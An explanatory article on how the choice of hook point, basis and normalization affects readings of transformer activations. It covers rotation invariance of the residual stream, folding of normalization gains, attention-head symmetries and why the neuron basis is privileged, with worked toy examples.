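# Choice of basis, layer and normalization in reading neural network activations

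## What must be chosen before an activation can be read

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output through a long series of intermediate results. Each of these is an activation, the vector of numbers that the network computes at one place in its structure for one position in the input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, record activations and look for meaning in them. For example, they may look for a sign that the text is in French or that a statement in it is false.

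Anyone who can run a model on their own machine can record its activations exactly, but they must first choose where in the network to record, which basis to use, and how to scale the values. Software defaults usually determine these choices, so they get little discussion. The choices change the recorded values, sometimes drastically, and claims about what a model represents usually rest on those values.

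### One block of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model first looks up a stored vector, called an embedding, for each token. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every later layer adds its output. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

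The stream then passes through a stack of blocks. In most current designs one block computes the following:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(x))$$

$$x_{\text{post}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(x_{\text{mid}}))$$

Here x is the stream at one token position as it enters the block. Norm makes a rescaled copy of x. The attention layer takes that copy, together with the copies at earlier positions, and computes a new vector with as many dimensions as x. This is the only step in the block that moves information from one token to another. The model adds the new vector to x itself, not to the rescaled copy, and the sum is x_mid. The second line repeats the pattern with an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which handles each position separately. The model adds the MLP's output to x_mid to get x_post, which is the x of the next block. After the last block, the model normalizes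 the stream once more and applies the unembedding, the final matrix, which turns the stream into one score per vocabulary token. A higher score means the model gives that token a higher probability of coming next.

Engineers call this a pre-norm block because the normalization comes before each layer. *Beyond Importance* (2026) uses the same two equations for GPT-2 small (OpenAI, 2019) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (Alibaba, 2024). At this level of description, the two models differ only in the type of normalization. GPT-2 small has LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates from each coordinate and divides the result by their standard deviation. Qwen2.5-1.5B has RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides each coordinate by the root mean square of the coordinates. Both then multiply each coordinate by a learned factor, and LayerNorm also adds a learned offset. Researchers also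 use the word "normalization" for rescaling that they apply themselves to recorded data, so "normalized activations" can refer to the output of the model's own normalization or to data rescaled afterward.

The MLP multiplies its input by a matrix to get a hidden layer, typically four times as wide as the residual stream. It then applies a nonlinear function to each number in the hidden layer separately. The simplest such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A second matrix brings the result back to the width of the stream. A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden layer, taken just after the nonlinearity, though usage varies. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026), for instance, also calls the coordinates of the residual stream neurons, but notes that no nonlinearity acts on those one by one. The narrow sense is safer because the case for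 reading neurons depends largely on the nonlinearity.

### A vector and the numbers that describe it

An activation is a vector, an arrow with a length and a direction. Writing it as a list of numbers requires choosing a basis, the set of directions along which to split it into coordinates. A computer shows only the list, so it is easy to treat the list and the activation as the same thing.

Suppose a railway station lies 300 metres east and 400 metres north of the town hall. If an avenue runs straight from the town hall to the station, the station is also 500 metres along that avenue and 0 metres to the side. The pairs (300, 400) and (500, 0) describe the same displacement, and we can only say whether a pair is correct once we know which directions its numbers refer to.

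A computer has to store a vector in some basis, and the one it uses is called the standard basis. "Raw" activations are generally activations in these coordinates. Every layer adds to the residual stream in the standard basis, which makes it convenient to compare contributions from different depths. *Weight Patching* (2026) accordingly treats the stream as a "common coordinate system" for attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) and MLP neurons.

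However, the fact that stored coordinates are convenient for comparison is a weak reason to expect each one to have a meaning. An analyst can switch to another basis by rotating the activations with an orthogonal matrix, which preserves all lengths and angles. Elhage and colleagues went further, claiming that one could rotate the residual stream along with all the matrices that interact with it and leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

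### Two correct reports on one token

A researcher must also specify the hook point, which is the exact place in the forward pass (the run from input to output) where they record or change an activation. In TransformerLens, a widely used open-source library, a hook point is a small named module at a fixed position in the model. The module passes its input on unchanged, but a researcher can attach a function to it that copies, edits or replaces the vector. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* documents this mechanism.

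An invented example shows how much the reading of an activation depends on the choice of basis, layer and normalization. The toy model has a two-dimensional residual stream and uses RMSNorm, with all learned factors equal to one. The table shows one token's activations through one block, in the standard basis.

| Place in the block | Vector | Value for this token |
|---|---|---|
| Stream entering the block | x | (2, 1) |
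| After the first normalization | Norm(x) | (1.26, 0.63) |
| Output of the attention layer | Attention(Norm(x)) | (−1, 6) |
| Stream between the two layers | x_mid | (1, 7) |
| After the second normalization | Norm(x_mid) | (0.2, 1.4) |
| Hidden layer of the MLP | the neurons | eight numbers, one per neuron |
| Output of the MLP | MLP(Norm(x_mid)) | (4, −2) |
| Stream leaving the block | x_post | (5, 5) |

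Two researchers, Ines and Tom, study this token. Ines records x_mid as the computer stores it, gets (1, 7), and reports that the second coordinate is seven times the first. Tom records the vector after normalization, because that is what the MLP receives. He also suspects that the direction (0.6, 0.8) means something, so he rotates the basis to make that its first direction and (−0.8, 0.6) its second. He gets (1.24, 0.68) and reports that the first coordinate is nearly twice the second.

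Both lists are correct, and they describe vectors with the same direction but different lengths. Rotating Tom's list back gives (0.2, 1.4), and multiplying by five gives (1, 7). Five is the root mean square of x_mid, which the model divided by. If Tom did not save that number, he cannot recover it from his list, because a stream of (10, 70) would have given him the same two numbers. A rotation loses no information, but this type of rescaling discards the vector's length. LayerNorm would also have discarded the mean of the coordinates.

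Recording at a different place in the stream matters more than using a different basis or scale. If Tom had recorded x_post, he would have had (5, 5) in the standard basis and (7, −1) in his own. No change of basis or scale that works for vectors in general will turn Ines's record into this one, because the MLP adds its output between the two places. She could compute x_post from x_mid only by running the MLP.

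*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) trains probes, small models that predict a property of the text from an activation. It distinguishes "convention A", the residual stream as it stands, from "convention B", the same vector after layer normalization. There is a reasonable argument for each, since convention B gives the vector that the next layer works on, while convention A gives the vector that the block carries forward, including its length, which has no upper bound in a pre-norm model.

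Even the name of a hook point can fail to identify where an activation is read. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists "attn.hook_out" twice, once as the residual stream after attention and once as the attention layer's own output. In the toy model, the residual stream after attention is (1, 7) and the attention layer's output is (−1, 6). Both vectors have the same number of dimensions, so checking the shape of the data would not reveal a mix-up.

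### Program memory and its variables

Ines and Tom have so far described a vector without attaching a meaning to any part of it. A well-known comparison with computer programs explains why the description has to come first. Olah's June 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, likens studying a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled program when only the machine code is available. The network's parameters correspond to the program's code, its architecture to the processor that runs the code, and its activations to the program's memory at a given moment. A neuron, or some other direction in the activation space, corresponds to a variable.

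A reader cannot understand a line of code such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for, and a reverse engineer has no variable names to go by. Olah added that the engineer must also divide the memory, which is one long row of bytes, into variables before assigning meanings to them.

The same four bytes can represent different numbers depending on how they are read. The bytes 42 28 00 00 (in hexadecimal, most significant byte first) are 16,936 and 0 as two short integers, 1,109,917,696 as one long integer, and 42 as a floating-point number. An engineer checking whether they hold someone's age would need the floating-point reading.

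An activation vector with thousands of dimensions is too large to understand as a whole, because the number of cases to examine grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Olah's solution is to break the vector into pieces that a person can understand one at a time. He allowed for exceptions, such as a transformer without MLPs, where one can describe the operations in terms of the model's inputs and outputs and largely avoid decomposing activations. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe a general procedure that also starts with decomposition. Researchers decompose the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. If a hypothesis fails, the fault may lie in the decomposition. Sharkey and colleagues also warn against taking the parts from the architecture diagram, since neurons, attention heads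 and whole layers have all proved to be poor units of meaning.

The comparison with computer memory has limits, which make activations look harder to read. Memory can be divided only between bits, so there are finitely many ways to segment it, whereas a vector space has infinitely many bases. A compiled program also had variables to begin with, because a programmer wrote them, but Olah explicitly assumed that a network's activations consist of separate, understandable pieces. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare these pieces to subatomic particles, because researchers cannot see them in the record and have to posit them first.

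### Is the record neutral?

Philosophers of science call an observation theory-laden when its content depends on the observer's assumptions. Norwood Russell Hanson argued in 1958 that seeing is theory-laden, and Thomas Kuhn developed the idea in 1962 with the example of a swinging stone. A follower of Aristotle, who takes the stone to be falling under constraint, would measure its weight, the height it was raised to and the time it needs to come to rest. Galileo, who takes the swing for a constrained circular motion, would measure the radius, the angle and the time per swing. Both sets of measurements would be correct, but they would have little in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) extends Hanson's point from seeing to instruments, noting that a thermometer reading is evidence about a patient's temperature only if certain assumptions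 about thermometers hold, even if the doctor has never thought about them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that in interpretability "our observations are exactly precise" and experiments perfectly reproducible, but also that all observations are theory-laden. The two claims are compatible because precision concerns only the digits, and Ines and Tom could both have been right to the twentieth decimal place. The open question is whether the list of numbers is neutral data, interpreted only when somebody declares that a direction stands for French or for falsehood, or whether choosing the hook point, basis and scale already interprets it. The answer depends largely on whether the trained network itself treats some directions or places differently from others. If it does, a researcher's choice can be right or wrong about the network. Otherwise the choice is a convention, and any finding that changes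 with it is partly a finding about the researcher's notation.

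## Rotating the residual stream without changing the model

The choice of basis looks most like a convention in a transformer's residual stream, because the stream can be rotated without changing the model, as Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved this in *SliceGPT*. They wanted to shrink language models by deleting dimensions of the stream, so they needed to know which changes of basis leave the model's output unchanged. The proof is short, but it depends on the type of normalization. It also shows which readings of the stream stay the same after a rotation.

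### The proof, step by step

Let x be the stream at one token position, a column of d numbers. Let R be an orthogonal matrix, which means that RᵀR = I, where Rᵀ is R with its rows and columns swapped and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. So Rᵀ undoes R. R also preserves length, since the squared length of Rx is xᵀRᵀRx = xᵀx. Reflections satisfy the same equation, and *ProcrustesGPT* (2025), another work on model compression, counts them as "rotations".

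The aim is to build a second model whose stream is Rx wherever the first model's stream is x, and whose output scores are the same. Every matrix that touches the stream either reads from it or writes to it. The readers are the query, key and value matrices of the attention layers, the first matrix of each MLP, and the unembedding. The writers are the embedding tables (for tokens and, in some models, positions), the output matrix of each attention layer, and the second matrix of each MLP. The second model uses these weights:

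$$W_{\text{read}} \rightarrow W_{\text{read}} R^\top \qquad\qquad W_{\text{write}} \rightarrow R\, W_{\text{write}}$$

R also multiplies any constant vector (a bias) that a layer adds to its output. Biases inside the layer stay as they are. Suppose for now that the model uses RMSNorm with all learned factors equal to one.

1. The new embedding tables hold the old vectors multiplied by R, so the stream starts at Rx.
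2. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square, which depends only on its length. Rx is as long as x, so Norm(Rx) = R Norm(x).
3. A reading matrix now returns W RᵀR Norm(x) = W Norm(x). The queries, keys, values and inputs to the neurons are the same numbers as in the first model.
4. The layer therefore computes the same internal result h in both models. The new writing matrix turns it into RWh, which is the old output rotated.
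5. The model adds this to the stream and gets Rx + RWh = R(x + Wh). The stream leaving the layer is again the old stream rotated, and steps 2 to 5 repeat for every later layer.
6. The unembedding cancels R as any other reader does, so every vocabulary token gets its old score.

The nonlinear operations still give the same outputs because they all take place in step 4, between a reader and a writer, where the numbers have not changed. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these operations therefore don't need to be rotationally symmetric. The argument is not specific to language. *GLF-Q* (2026) applies one shared rotation to vision transformers, where the embeddings represent image patches and the last reader is a classifier.

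### An example in two dimensions

Take the rotation

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

and a toy model with one neuron. The neuron takes the product of its reader with the stream, and the model adds that many copies of the neuron's writer to the stream. The table leaves out normalization, which would divide by the same number in both columns.

| Quantity | Original model | Rotated model |
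|---|---|---|
| Stream before the neuron | (3, 4) | (5, 0) |
| Reader | (1, 0) | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Value of the neuron | 3 | 3 |
| Writer | (1, −1) | (−0.2, −1.4) |
| Stream after the neuron | (6, 1) | (4.4, −4.2) |
| Unembedding row for token A | (1, 1) | (1.4, −0.2) |
| Unembedding row for token B | (0, 2) | (1.6, 1.2) |
| Scores for A and B | 7 and 2 | 7 and 2 |

A researcher who records (5, 0) might report that this token uses only the first dimension of the stream, but one who records (3, 4) might report that it uses both about equally. The two models give the same scores on every input, so no test of their behaviour could show which report is right.

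Every layer must use the same R, because adding two vectors only makes sense if both are in the same basis. If an engineer rotates everything in the example except the neuron's writer, the model adds 3 × (1, −1) to (5, 0) and gets (8, −3), and the scores come out as 11.8 and 9.2 instead of 7 and 2. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, tested this in a small, randomly initialized transformer of about one million parameters. The predicted probabilities for the next token stayed essentially the same with one shared rotation but shifted noticeably when each matrix got its own random rotation.

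Ashkboos and colleagues ran into this constraint when they wanted a different rotation for each block, because the directions along which the activations varied most differed from block to block. They had to insert an extra matrix into the path that carries the stream past each layer, to convert from one basis to the next. No existing weight can absorb that matrix, so it adds computation. Without such matrices, we can choose only a single rotation for the whole network, so coordinate 17 refers to the same direction at layer 3 as at layer 20.

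The choice of rotation is still very large, since specifying one for the 4,096-dimensional stream of Llama 3.1 8B (Meta, 2024) takes about 8.4 million independent numbers. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that R can also be a tall matrix with perpendicular columns of length one, which gives a model that computes the same function with more coordinates in its stream.

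### Why only rotations will do

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) wrote more broadly that one could transform the stream by "an arbitrary full-rank linear transformation", meaning any invertible linear map, including maps that stretch some directions more than others. Most of the proof still holds for such a map S if the readers use its inverse instead of Rᵀ. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), a paper on how much of a model's last layer an attacker can recover from its outputs, proves the invariance for every invertible S in a transformer without normalization.

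With normalization, step 2 fails. If S doubles the first coordinate, it turns (3, 4), which has length 5, into (6, 4), which has length 7.2. It turns (4, 3), which also has length 5, into (8, 3), which has length 8.5. After the model has normalized these vectors and the readers have undone S, the first is 0.69 times as long as it should be and the second 0.59 times. Because this factor varies from token to token, it can't be folded into the weights.

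The only linear maps that change all lengths by the same factor are rotations, possibly combined with a uniform stretch of the whole stream. The stretch leaves the model almost unchanged. If an engineer multiplies every writer by ten, the stream becomes ten times longer and each normalization divides the ten out. This cancellation is exact only if the engineer also rescales the small constant that implementations add inside the square root to avoid dividing by zero. A rotation needs no such correction, as *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* also shows, because the constant is added to a squared length that the rotation doesn't change.

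So the 2023 wording describes an idealized transformer. If any invertible map could be applied to the residual stream without changing the model, lengths and angles in the stream would depend on the choice of basis, just as single coordinates do. With RMSNorm, only rotations and uniform stretches leave the model unchanged, and both preserve angles, so angles are a property of the model.

### Folding the gains into the next weights

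In real models, the learned factors, called gains, differ from one stored coordinate to the next, so the assumption that they all equal one doesn't hold.

Take gains of (2, 1) and leave out the division again. In the original model, (3, 4) becomes (6, 4), and the reader (0, 1) returns 4. In the rotated model, (5, 0) becomes (10, 0), and the rotated reader (0.8, 0.6) returns 8. The symmetry is broken. (The reader (1, 0) happens to return 6 in both models, so a check on one reader could miss the problem.)

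The solution is to move the gains before rotating anything. Write diag(g) for the matrix with the gains on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A reader computes W diag(g) Norm(x), and nothing forces the model to multiply by the gains first. An engineer can multiply the two matrices in advance and keep only the product:

$$W_{\text{read}}\,\text{diag}(g) \rightarrow W_{\text{read}}, \qquad g \rightarrow (1, 1, \dots, 1)$$

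Engineers call this folding. In the example, the reader (1, 0) becomes (2, 0), and (0, 1) stays the same. Their rotated versions, (1.2, −1.6) and (0.8, 0.6), give 6 and 4 when applied to (5, 0), the same values as before the rotation. Each normalization's gains go into the matrices that read its output, and the last normalization's gains go into the unembedding. Models that use one table as both embedding and unembedding need two after folding, because only the unembedding takes on the gains. *QuaRot* (2024), which rotates models so that they can run on 4-bit numbers, folds the gains first so that the rotation doesn't change the model's output.

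Folding the gains is convenient but not necessary. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* leaves them in place and multiplies each reader by diag(g) Rᵀ diag(g)⁻¹ to cancel them. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gains with arbitrary nonzero numbers and adjusts the readers to compensate, so the gains are as much a convention as the axes they refer to.

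Leaving out the gains can make a copied model look unrelated to the original. Earlier researchers tried to detect copies by comparing certain products of weight matrices, such as the embedding table multiplied by a head's query and key matrices. They seemed safe to use as fingerprints because a rotation of the stream cancels in them. Zhu and colleagues tested three such fingerprints, on which 1 is a perfect match. Llama 2 7B (Meta, 2023) and Vicuna, a model fine-tuned from it, scored 1.0, 0.99 and 0.99. But when they compared Llama 2 with a copy of itself in which they had changed both the rotation and the gains, the scores were 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10. AmberChat, an independently trained model, had similarly low scores of 0.13, −0.01 and 0.02. If the products had included the gains, as diag(g) between the embedding table and the readers, the changes to the copy would have cancelled.

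### Folding LayerNorm's centring into the writers

LayerNorm's gains fold in the same way, and its learned offset can go into the next layer's bias. Centring is harder to handle because the mean that LayerNorm subtracts depends on the basis. Centring (3, 4) and then rotating it gives (0.1, 0.7), while rotating it first and then centring gives (2.5, −2.5). Centring removes the part of the vector that lies along (1, 1, …, 1), so LayerNorm treats that direction differently from all others.

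Centring is nevertheless a linear operation, which one can write as multiplication by a fixed matrix C. Ashkboos and colleagues use this to turn a LayerNorm model into an RMSNorm model. Since C(x + y) = Cx + Cy, it makes no difference whether the model centres the sum or each vector that went into it. They therefore multiply every writer by C, including the embedding tables:

$$W_{\text{write}} \rightarrow C\, W_{\text{write}}$$

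Every vector that enters the stream now has a mean of zero, so the stream does too. Subtracting the mean inside LayerNorm therefore changes nothing, and the remaining operation is RMSNorm. The theorem then applies, and the engineer can rotate the stream freely.

This conversion preserves the function the model computes but removes the mean of the coordinates from the residual stream. No layer could have used that mean, because LayerNorm already subtracted it from each layer's input. The conversion can still change the measured similarity between two activations.

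According to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, an engineer who doesn't fold the centring can use only rotations that leave the all-ones direction in place or reverse it. Gong and colleagues state a looser condition, that LayerNorm with gains of one is enough for exact invariance. The example above contradicts this, and so does their own test, in which switching from RMSNorm to LayerNorm produced a very small shift rather than none. The shift was probably small because the network was untrained. A random vector has only about 1/d of its squared length along the all-ones direction, so centring hardly changes it. A trained model may write more along that direction, so the result is weak evidence that centring can be ignored in trained models.

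Changing the architecture can also make folding unnecessary. For their 2023 experiments, Elhage and colleagues trained a model without centring and with a single gain for all coordinates. Randomly rotating the trained model barely changed its loss.

### The separate freedom inside an attention head

Rotating the stream doesn't change an attention head's queries, keys or values, because R cancels before the model computes them. The basis inside each head can also be changed separately without changing the model.

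For every token, a head computes a query q, a key k and a value v from the normalized stream, often with 64 or 128 dimensions each. The score qᵀk determines how much the token with the query takes from the token with the key. The head converts the scores into weights that sum to one, adds up the values with those weights, and multiplies the sum by its output matrix W_O. If x and y are the normalized streams at the two positions, the score is

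$$q^\top k = (W_Q x)^\top (W_K y) = x^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\, y$$

and the vector that moves from the second token to the first is W_O W_V y, times a weight. Elhage and colleagues concluded that only the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V matter to the rest of the model. An engineer can therefore choose any invertible matrices A and B of the head's width and make these replacements:

$$W_Q \rightarrow A\,W_Q, \quad W_K \rightarrow (A^\top)^{-1} W_K, \qquad W_V \rightarrow B\,W_V, \quad W_O \rightarrow W_O B^{-1}$$

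Both products stay the same. A and B need not be rotations, because in the standard design there is no normalization between the two matrices of each pair. (Some recent models do normalize queries and keys, which restricts A.)

This freedom is greater than the one in the residual stream because it allows changes to lengths and angles. Let q = (1, 2) and k = (3, 1), with a score of 5. If A multiplies the query's first coordinate by ten, the key's first coordinate is divided by ten. The query becomes (10, 2) and the key (0.3, 1), and the score is still 5. But the key is now a third as long, and its largest coordinate is the second instead of the first. The cosine between query and key has dropped from 0.71 to 0.47. Statements such as "this key is unusually long" or "this query points almost the same way as that key" therefore depend on the basis, although rotations would not affect them.

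Many current models, including Llama, use rotary position encoding, which restricts A much more. This encoding splits the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The score then depends on how far apart the two tokens are. For A to cancel at every distance, it must commute with all of these rotations, meaning that applying A before or after a rotation gives the same result. If the speeds all differ, A cannot mix one pair with another. Within each pair, it can only rotate the two coordinates and scale them equally. That leaves two free numbers per pair, or 128 for a head of width 128, compared with 16,384 for an arbitrary invertible matrix.

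With rotary encoding, if a researcher finds that most of a head's score comes from one slowly turning pair of coordinates, that finding holds in every permitted basis, but the split between the two coordinates is arbitrary. Rotary encoding acts only on queries and keys, so it doesn't restrict the choice of basis for values.

Published treatments differ in how carefully they account for rotary encoding. Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy from Symmetry*, use one rotation for a head's queries and keys and another for its values, and restrict the query-key rotation when the model has rotary encoding. Zhu and colleagues allow any rotation of queries and keys in a Llama model, but their proof omits the rotary step from the attention scores. That part of the proof holds for Llama only if the rotation acts within each coordinate pair that rotary encoding rotates.

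### Which readouts survive

A readout is any quantity that a researcher computes from an activation and interprets. The table shows six common readouts for (3, 4) and for its rotated version (5, 0). Kurtosis here is the average fourth power of the coordinates divided by the square of their average second power. It is high when a few coordinates are much larger than the rest.

| Readout | Original | Rotated | What leaves it unchanged |
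|---|---|---|---|
| Product with the reader (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | Any invertible map, if the reader changes with it |
| Norm (length) | 5 | 5 | Rotations |
| Cosine with a second activation, (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 | Rotations and uniform stretches |
| First coordinate | 3 | 5 | Only maps that leave this coordinate alone |
| Top-k coordinates by size, for k = 1 | The second | The first | Sign flips and uniform stretches |
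| Kurtosis of the coordinates | 1.08 | 2 | Reordering, sign flips and uniform stretches |

The product and the cosine are invariant readouts, which keep their value under every change of basis that preserves the stream's function. Of these changes, only the uniform stretch alters the norm, and it cancels in the ratio of two norms, so that ratio is also invariant.

The condition in the first row is easy to overlook. The researcher has added the probe to read the stream, so the researcher has to rotate it along with the stream. The probe (1, 0) returns 5 if it is applied to (5, 0) without adjustment. A new probe trained on rotated activations can learn the rotated direction and do just as well, unless the training method favours certain coordinates. For example, a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values favours probes that use few coordinates.

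Yukhimchuk and colleagues use this dependence to protect private text. In their scheme, a user computes the embeddings of a prompt, multiplies them by a secret rotation, and sends them to a server that runs a model with matching rotated weights. Without the rotation, someone at the server could try to recover the tokens by finding each vector's nearest entry in the public embedding table. The rotation puts the vectors in a different basis from the table, and it reduced token recovery, counted as having the right token among the ten best guesses, from over 35% to at most 1.3%. They also warn that someone at the server can still see lengths, distances between activations, attention scores and repetitions of the same token, which a rotation doesn't change.

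*SliceGPT* shows how much a claim about single coordinates can depend on the basis. Ashkboos and colleagues first tried deleting the rows or columns with the smallest norms from the weight matrices as stored. After a few deletions, the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose into the thousands. They then rotated the residual stream at each block so that its axes followed the activations' principal components, the directions that account for the most variation, and deleted the quarter of the axes that accounted for the least. The perplexity of Llama 2 70B rose only from 3.32 to 4.60. A researcher who tested the stored coordinates one by one might have concluded that the model needs nearly all of its dimensions.

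However, a coordinate that changes under rotation may still mean something. The proof shows that many sets of weights compute the same function, but not that training is equally likely to produce each of them. A training method could favour weights whose stored coordinates are special. An invariant readout cannot detect this, since it has the same value in every basis. Elhage and colleagues chose kurtosis for their 2023 experiments because it depends on the basis. If a model writes its features in arbitrary directions, the coordinates of an activation should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. A clearly higher average would mean that the stored coordinates are not arbitrary.

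## Why neurons are a different case

Rotating the residual stream leaves every neuron's value unchanged. Rotating the hidden layer, by putting a rotation R into the MLP's first matrix and Rᵀ into its second, generally changes the MLP's output because the nonlinearity between the two matrices acts on each coordinate separately.

### What ReLU does to a rotation

Take two neurons whose inputs to ReLU are z = (3, −4), and the same R as before.

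| Order of operations | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, then R | (3, 0) | (1.8, −2.4) |
| R, then ReLU | (−1.4, −4.8) | (0, 0) |

The rotated model would give the same output only if both orders gave the same result. In the first row, Rᵀ recovers (3, 0). In the second row, both neurons are zero, and no matrix can turn (0, 0) back into (3, 0).

A rotation passes through RMSNorm, which is also nonlinear, but ReLU depends on the sign of each coordinate, which a rotation can change.

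Some changes to the hidden layer do work. An engineer can put the neurons in a different order, and with ReLU can also multiply any neuron by a positive number, because ReLU(2 × 3) = 2 × ReLU(3). If P is a matrix that reorders coordinates and D is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, the replacement is

$$W_{\text{in}} \rightarrow P D\, W_{\text{in}}, \qquad W_{\text{out}} \rightarrow W_{\text{out}}\, (P D)^{-1}$$

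with any bias inside the hidden layer multiplied by PD too. A negative multiple fails, since ReLU(−3) is 0 and not −3.

No other linear change of basis works for every input. A new neuron would compute ReLU(a·z) for some weights a, and its graph would bend only where a·z = 0. The graph of a weighted sum of several old neurons bends in several places, wherever one of their inputs crosses zero. The two can match only if the new neuron is a positive multiple of a single old one.

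Smoother nonlinearities leave even less freedom to change the basis. GPT-2 uses GELU, for which GELU(1) is 0.84 but GELU(2) is 1.95 rather than twice that, 1.68. Rescaling a neuron therefore changes the output, and reordering neurons is the only change that preserves it. In a ReLU model, rescaling does not affect whether a neuron is twice as active as it was on the previous token, but it can affect whether that neuron is twice as active as another.

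### Gated MLPs

Most current language models, including Llama, have a gated MLP, which multiplies two hidden vectors together:

$$h = \text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,h$$

Here x is the normalized stream, ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and SiLU multiplies each number by a factor between 0 and 1 that grows with the number. A neuron in such a model is one coordinate of the product h, and it is computed from x using two weight vectors instead of one.

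The multiplication would rule out rotations even without SiLU. If the two vectors are (1, 2) and (3, 4), their elementwise product is (3, 8), which R turns into (8.2, 2.4). Rotating both vectors first gives (2.2, 0.4) and (5, 0), whose product is (11, 0).

SiLU prevents an engineer from rescaling the gate, but no nonlinearity acts on the output of W_up alone. The engineer can therefore multiply a row of W_up by any nonzero number and divide the matching column of W_down by it without changing the layer's output. Because that number can be negative, the sign of a gated neuron's activation is a convention, whereas a ReLU neuron's activation is never negative.

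### Two claims about neurons

A basis is privileged if the architecture or training treats its directions differently from arbitrary ones. The calculations above show that the architecture privileges the neuron basis, but they apply equally to a network with random weights, in which no neuron means anything. Only experiments can support the separate claim that each neuron in a trained network has a single meaning.

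Olah used "privileged basis" to mean the tendency of features to line up with neurons. He compared this to computer memory, where programmers are encouraged to store things in whole bytes because the processor has operations on bytes. Activation functions similarly make the neuron directions useful.

The example with (3, −4) shows why aligning features with neurons might help. Suppose the first number is evidence that a text is French and the second is evidence that it is a contract. With one neuron for each, ReLU keeps the evidence for French and removes the strong evidence against a contract, giving (3, 0). If the same evidence is rotated so that both neurons receive negative inputs, ReLU sets both to zero and the later layers receive no evidence about French. This creates some pressure during training to align features with neurons, but other pressures may outweigh it.

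### Early tests on image classifiers

Researchers used to study a neuron in an image classifier by finding the images that activated it most. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues did the same for random directions. For a layer whose activations on image x form the vector φ(x), they looked for the images with the highest φ(x)·eᵢ, where eᵢ is the axis of neuron i, and those with the highest φ(x)·v, where v is a random direction. They tried this on a network trained on handwritten digits and on AlexNet, a 2012 classifier of photographs, using images the networks had not been trained on.

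Szegedy and colleagues found that the top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a unit. They concluded that the standard basis is no better than a random one for inspecting what a layer represents. The evidence was informal, as they judged the images by eye and, for the digits, printed four rows for units and four for random directions.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, replaced visual judgment with a score. They assembled a dataset of images with 1,197 labels for colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. A unit in a convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in an image, so it produces a map with one value per position.

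1. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset.
2. Enlarge the unit's map to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
3. For each label, count the pixels that both the unit and the label mark, and divide by the number that at least one of them marks.
4. If the best label scores above 0.04, count the unit as a detector for it.

A layer's interpretability is the number of different labels it has a detector for. As a check, Zhou and colleagues had human raters judge written descriptions of units, and the raters accepted descriptions for 194 of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Of these descriptions, 114 were of objects.

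Zhou and colleagues then applied random rotations to a layer's activations and scored the new axes the same way. The number of detectors fell, even though a classifier can do just as well with the rotated activations. If meaningful directions were equally common everywhere in the space, the number should have stayed about the same, so they concluded that training had produced a special basis. They also cited a comparison of networks trained from different random starting points, in which many units came out alike. There would be no reason to expect single units to match if the basis were arbitrary. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) later reported many interpretable units in the leading image models of its time.

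A unit could still have more than one meaning. When a unit passed the threshold for several labels, Zhou and colleagues kept only the best one. The threshold of 0.04 is also lenient. If a unit and the label "lamp" each mark 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 80 pixels is enough (80 divided by the 1,920 pixels marked by either one is 0.042), even though 92% of the pixels the unit marks are not lamps.

### Why both results can be right

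Random directions can look meaningful even though the unit axes match human concepts better. Similar images tend to produce similar activations, so the images furthest along any direction often resemble one another. A person looking at ten of them can usually name something they share, especially if the name can be complicated. Szegedy and colleagues described one random direction as sensitive to an "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke", and described one unit in almost the same terms. Zhou and colleagues required a match with a fixed label across the whole dataset, which random directions achieve less often than units do.

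The layers also differed. Szegedy and colleagues were interested in the last layer of features, which in AlexNet is fully connected, whereas Zhou and colleagues scored convolutional layers. According to *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), units in AlexNet's two fully connected hidden layers tend to respond to a variety of concepts. An image made to strongly activate one of these units showed a mixture of a yellow dog and a bathtub. If units in these layers are mixtures, a random combination of them may look no worse than a single unit.

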